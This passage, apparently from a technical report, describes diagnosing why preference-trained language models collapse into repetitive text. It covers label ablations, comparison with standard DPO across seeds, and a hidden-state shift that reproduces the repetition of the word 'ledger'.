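Every run collapses, including those with a single set of labels, so collapse doesn't require conflicting labels. Removing the conflicting pairs doesn't help. The small differences in final perplexity could easily come from the random seed.

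The team next suspects the loss, so it trains three models with standard DPO, keeping the starting model, labels and number of steps the same but varying the seed. Corpus perplexity stays near 13 in all three, and at most 2% of samples are repetitive. Three more runs with the original loss all collapse. These results suggest that the loss and its settings caused the collapse but don't show how.

For the final test, the team computes the average shift in hidden states between the SFT model and the collapsed one. Adding this shift to the SFT model's hidden states makes it repeat "ledger", while adding random shifts of the same length does not. The team keeps both sets of labels and switches to DPO.
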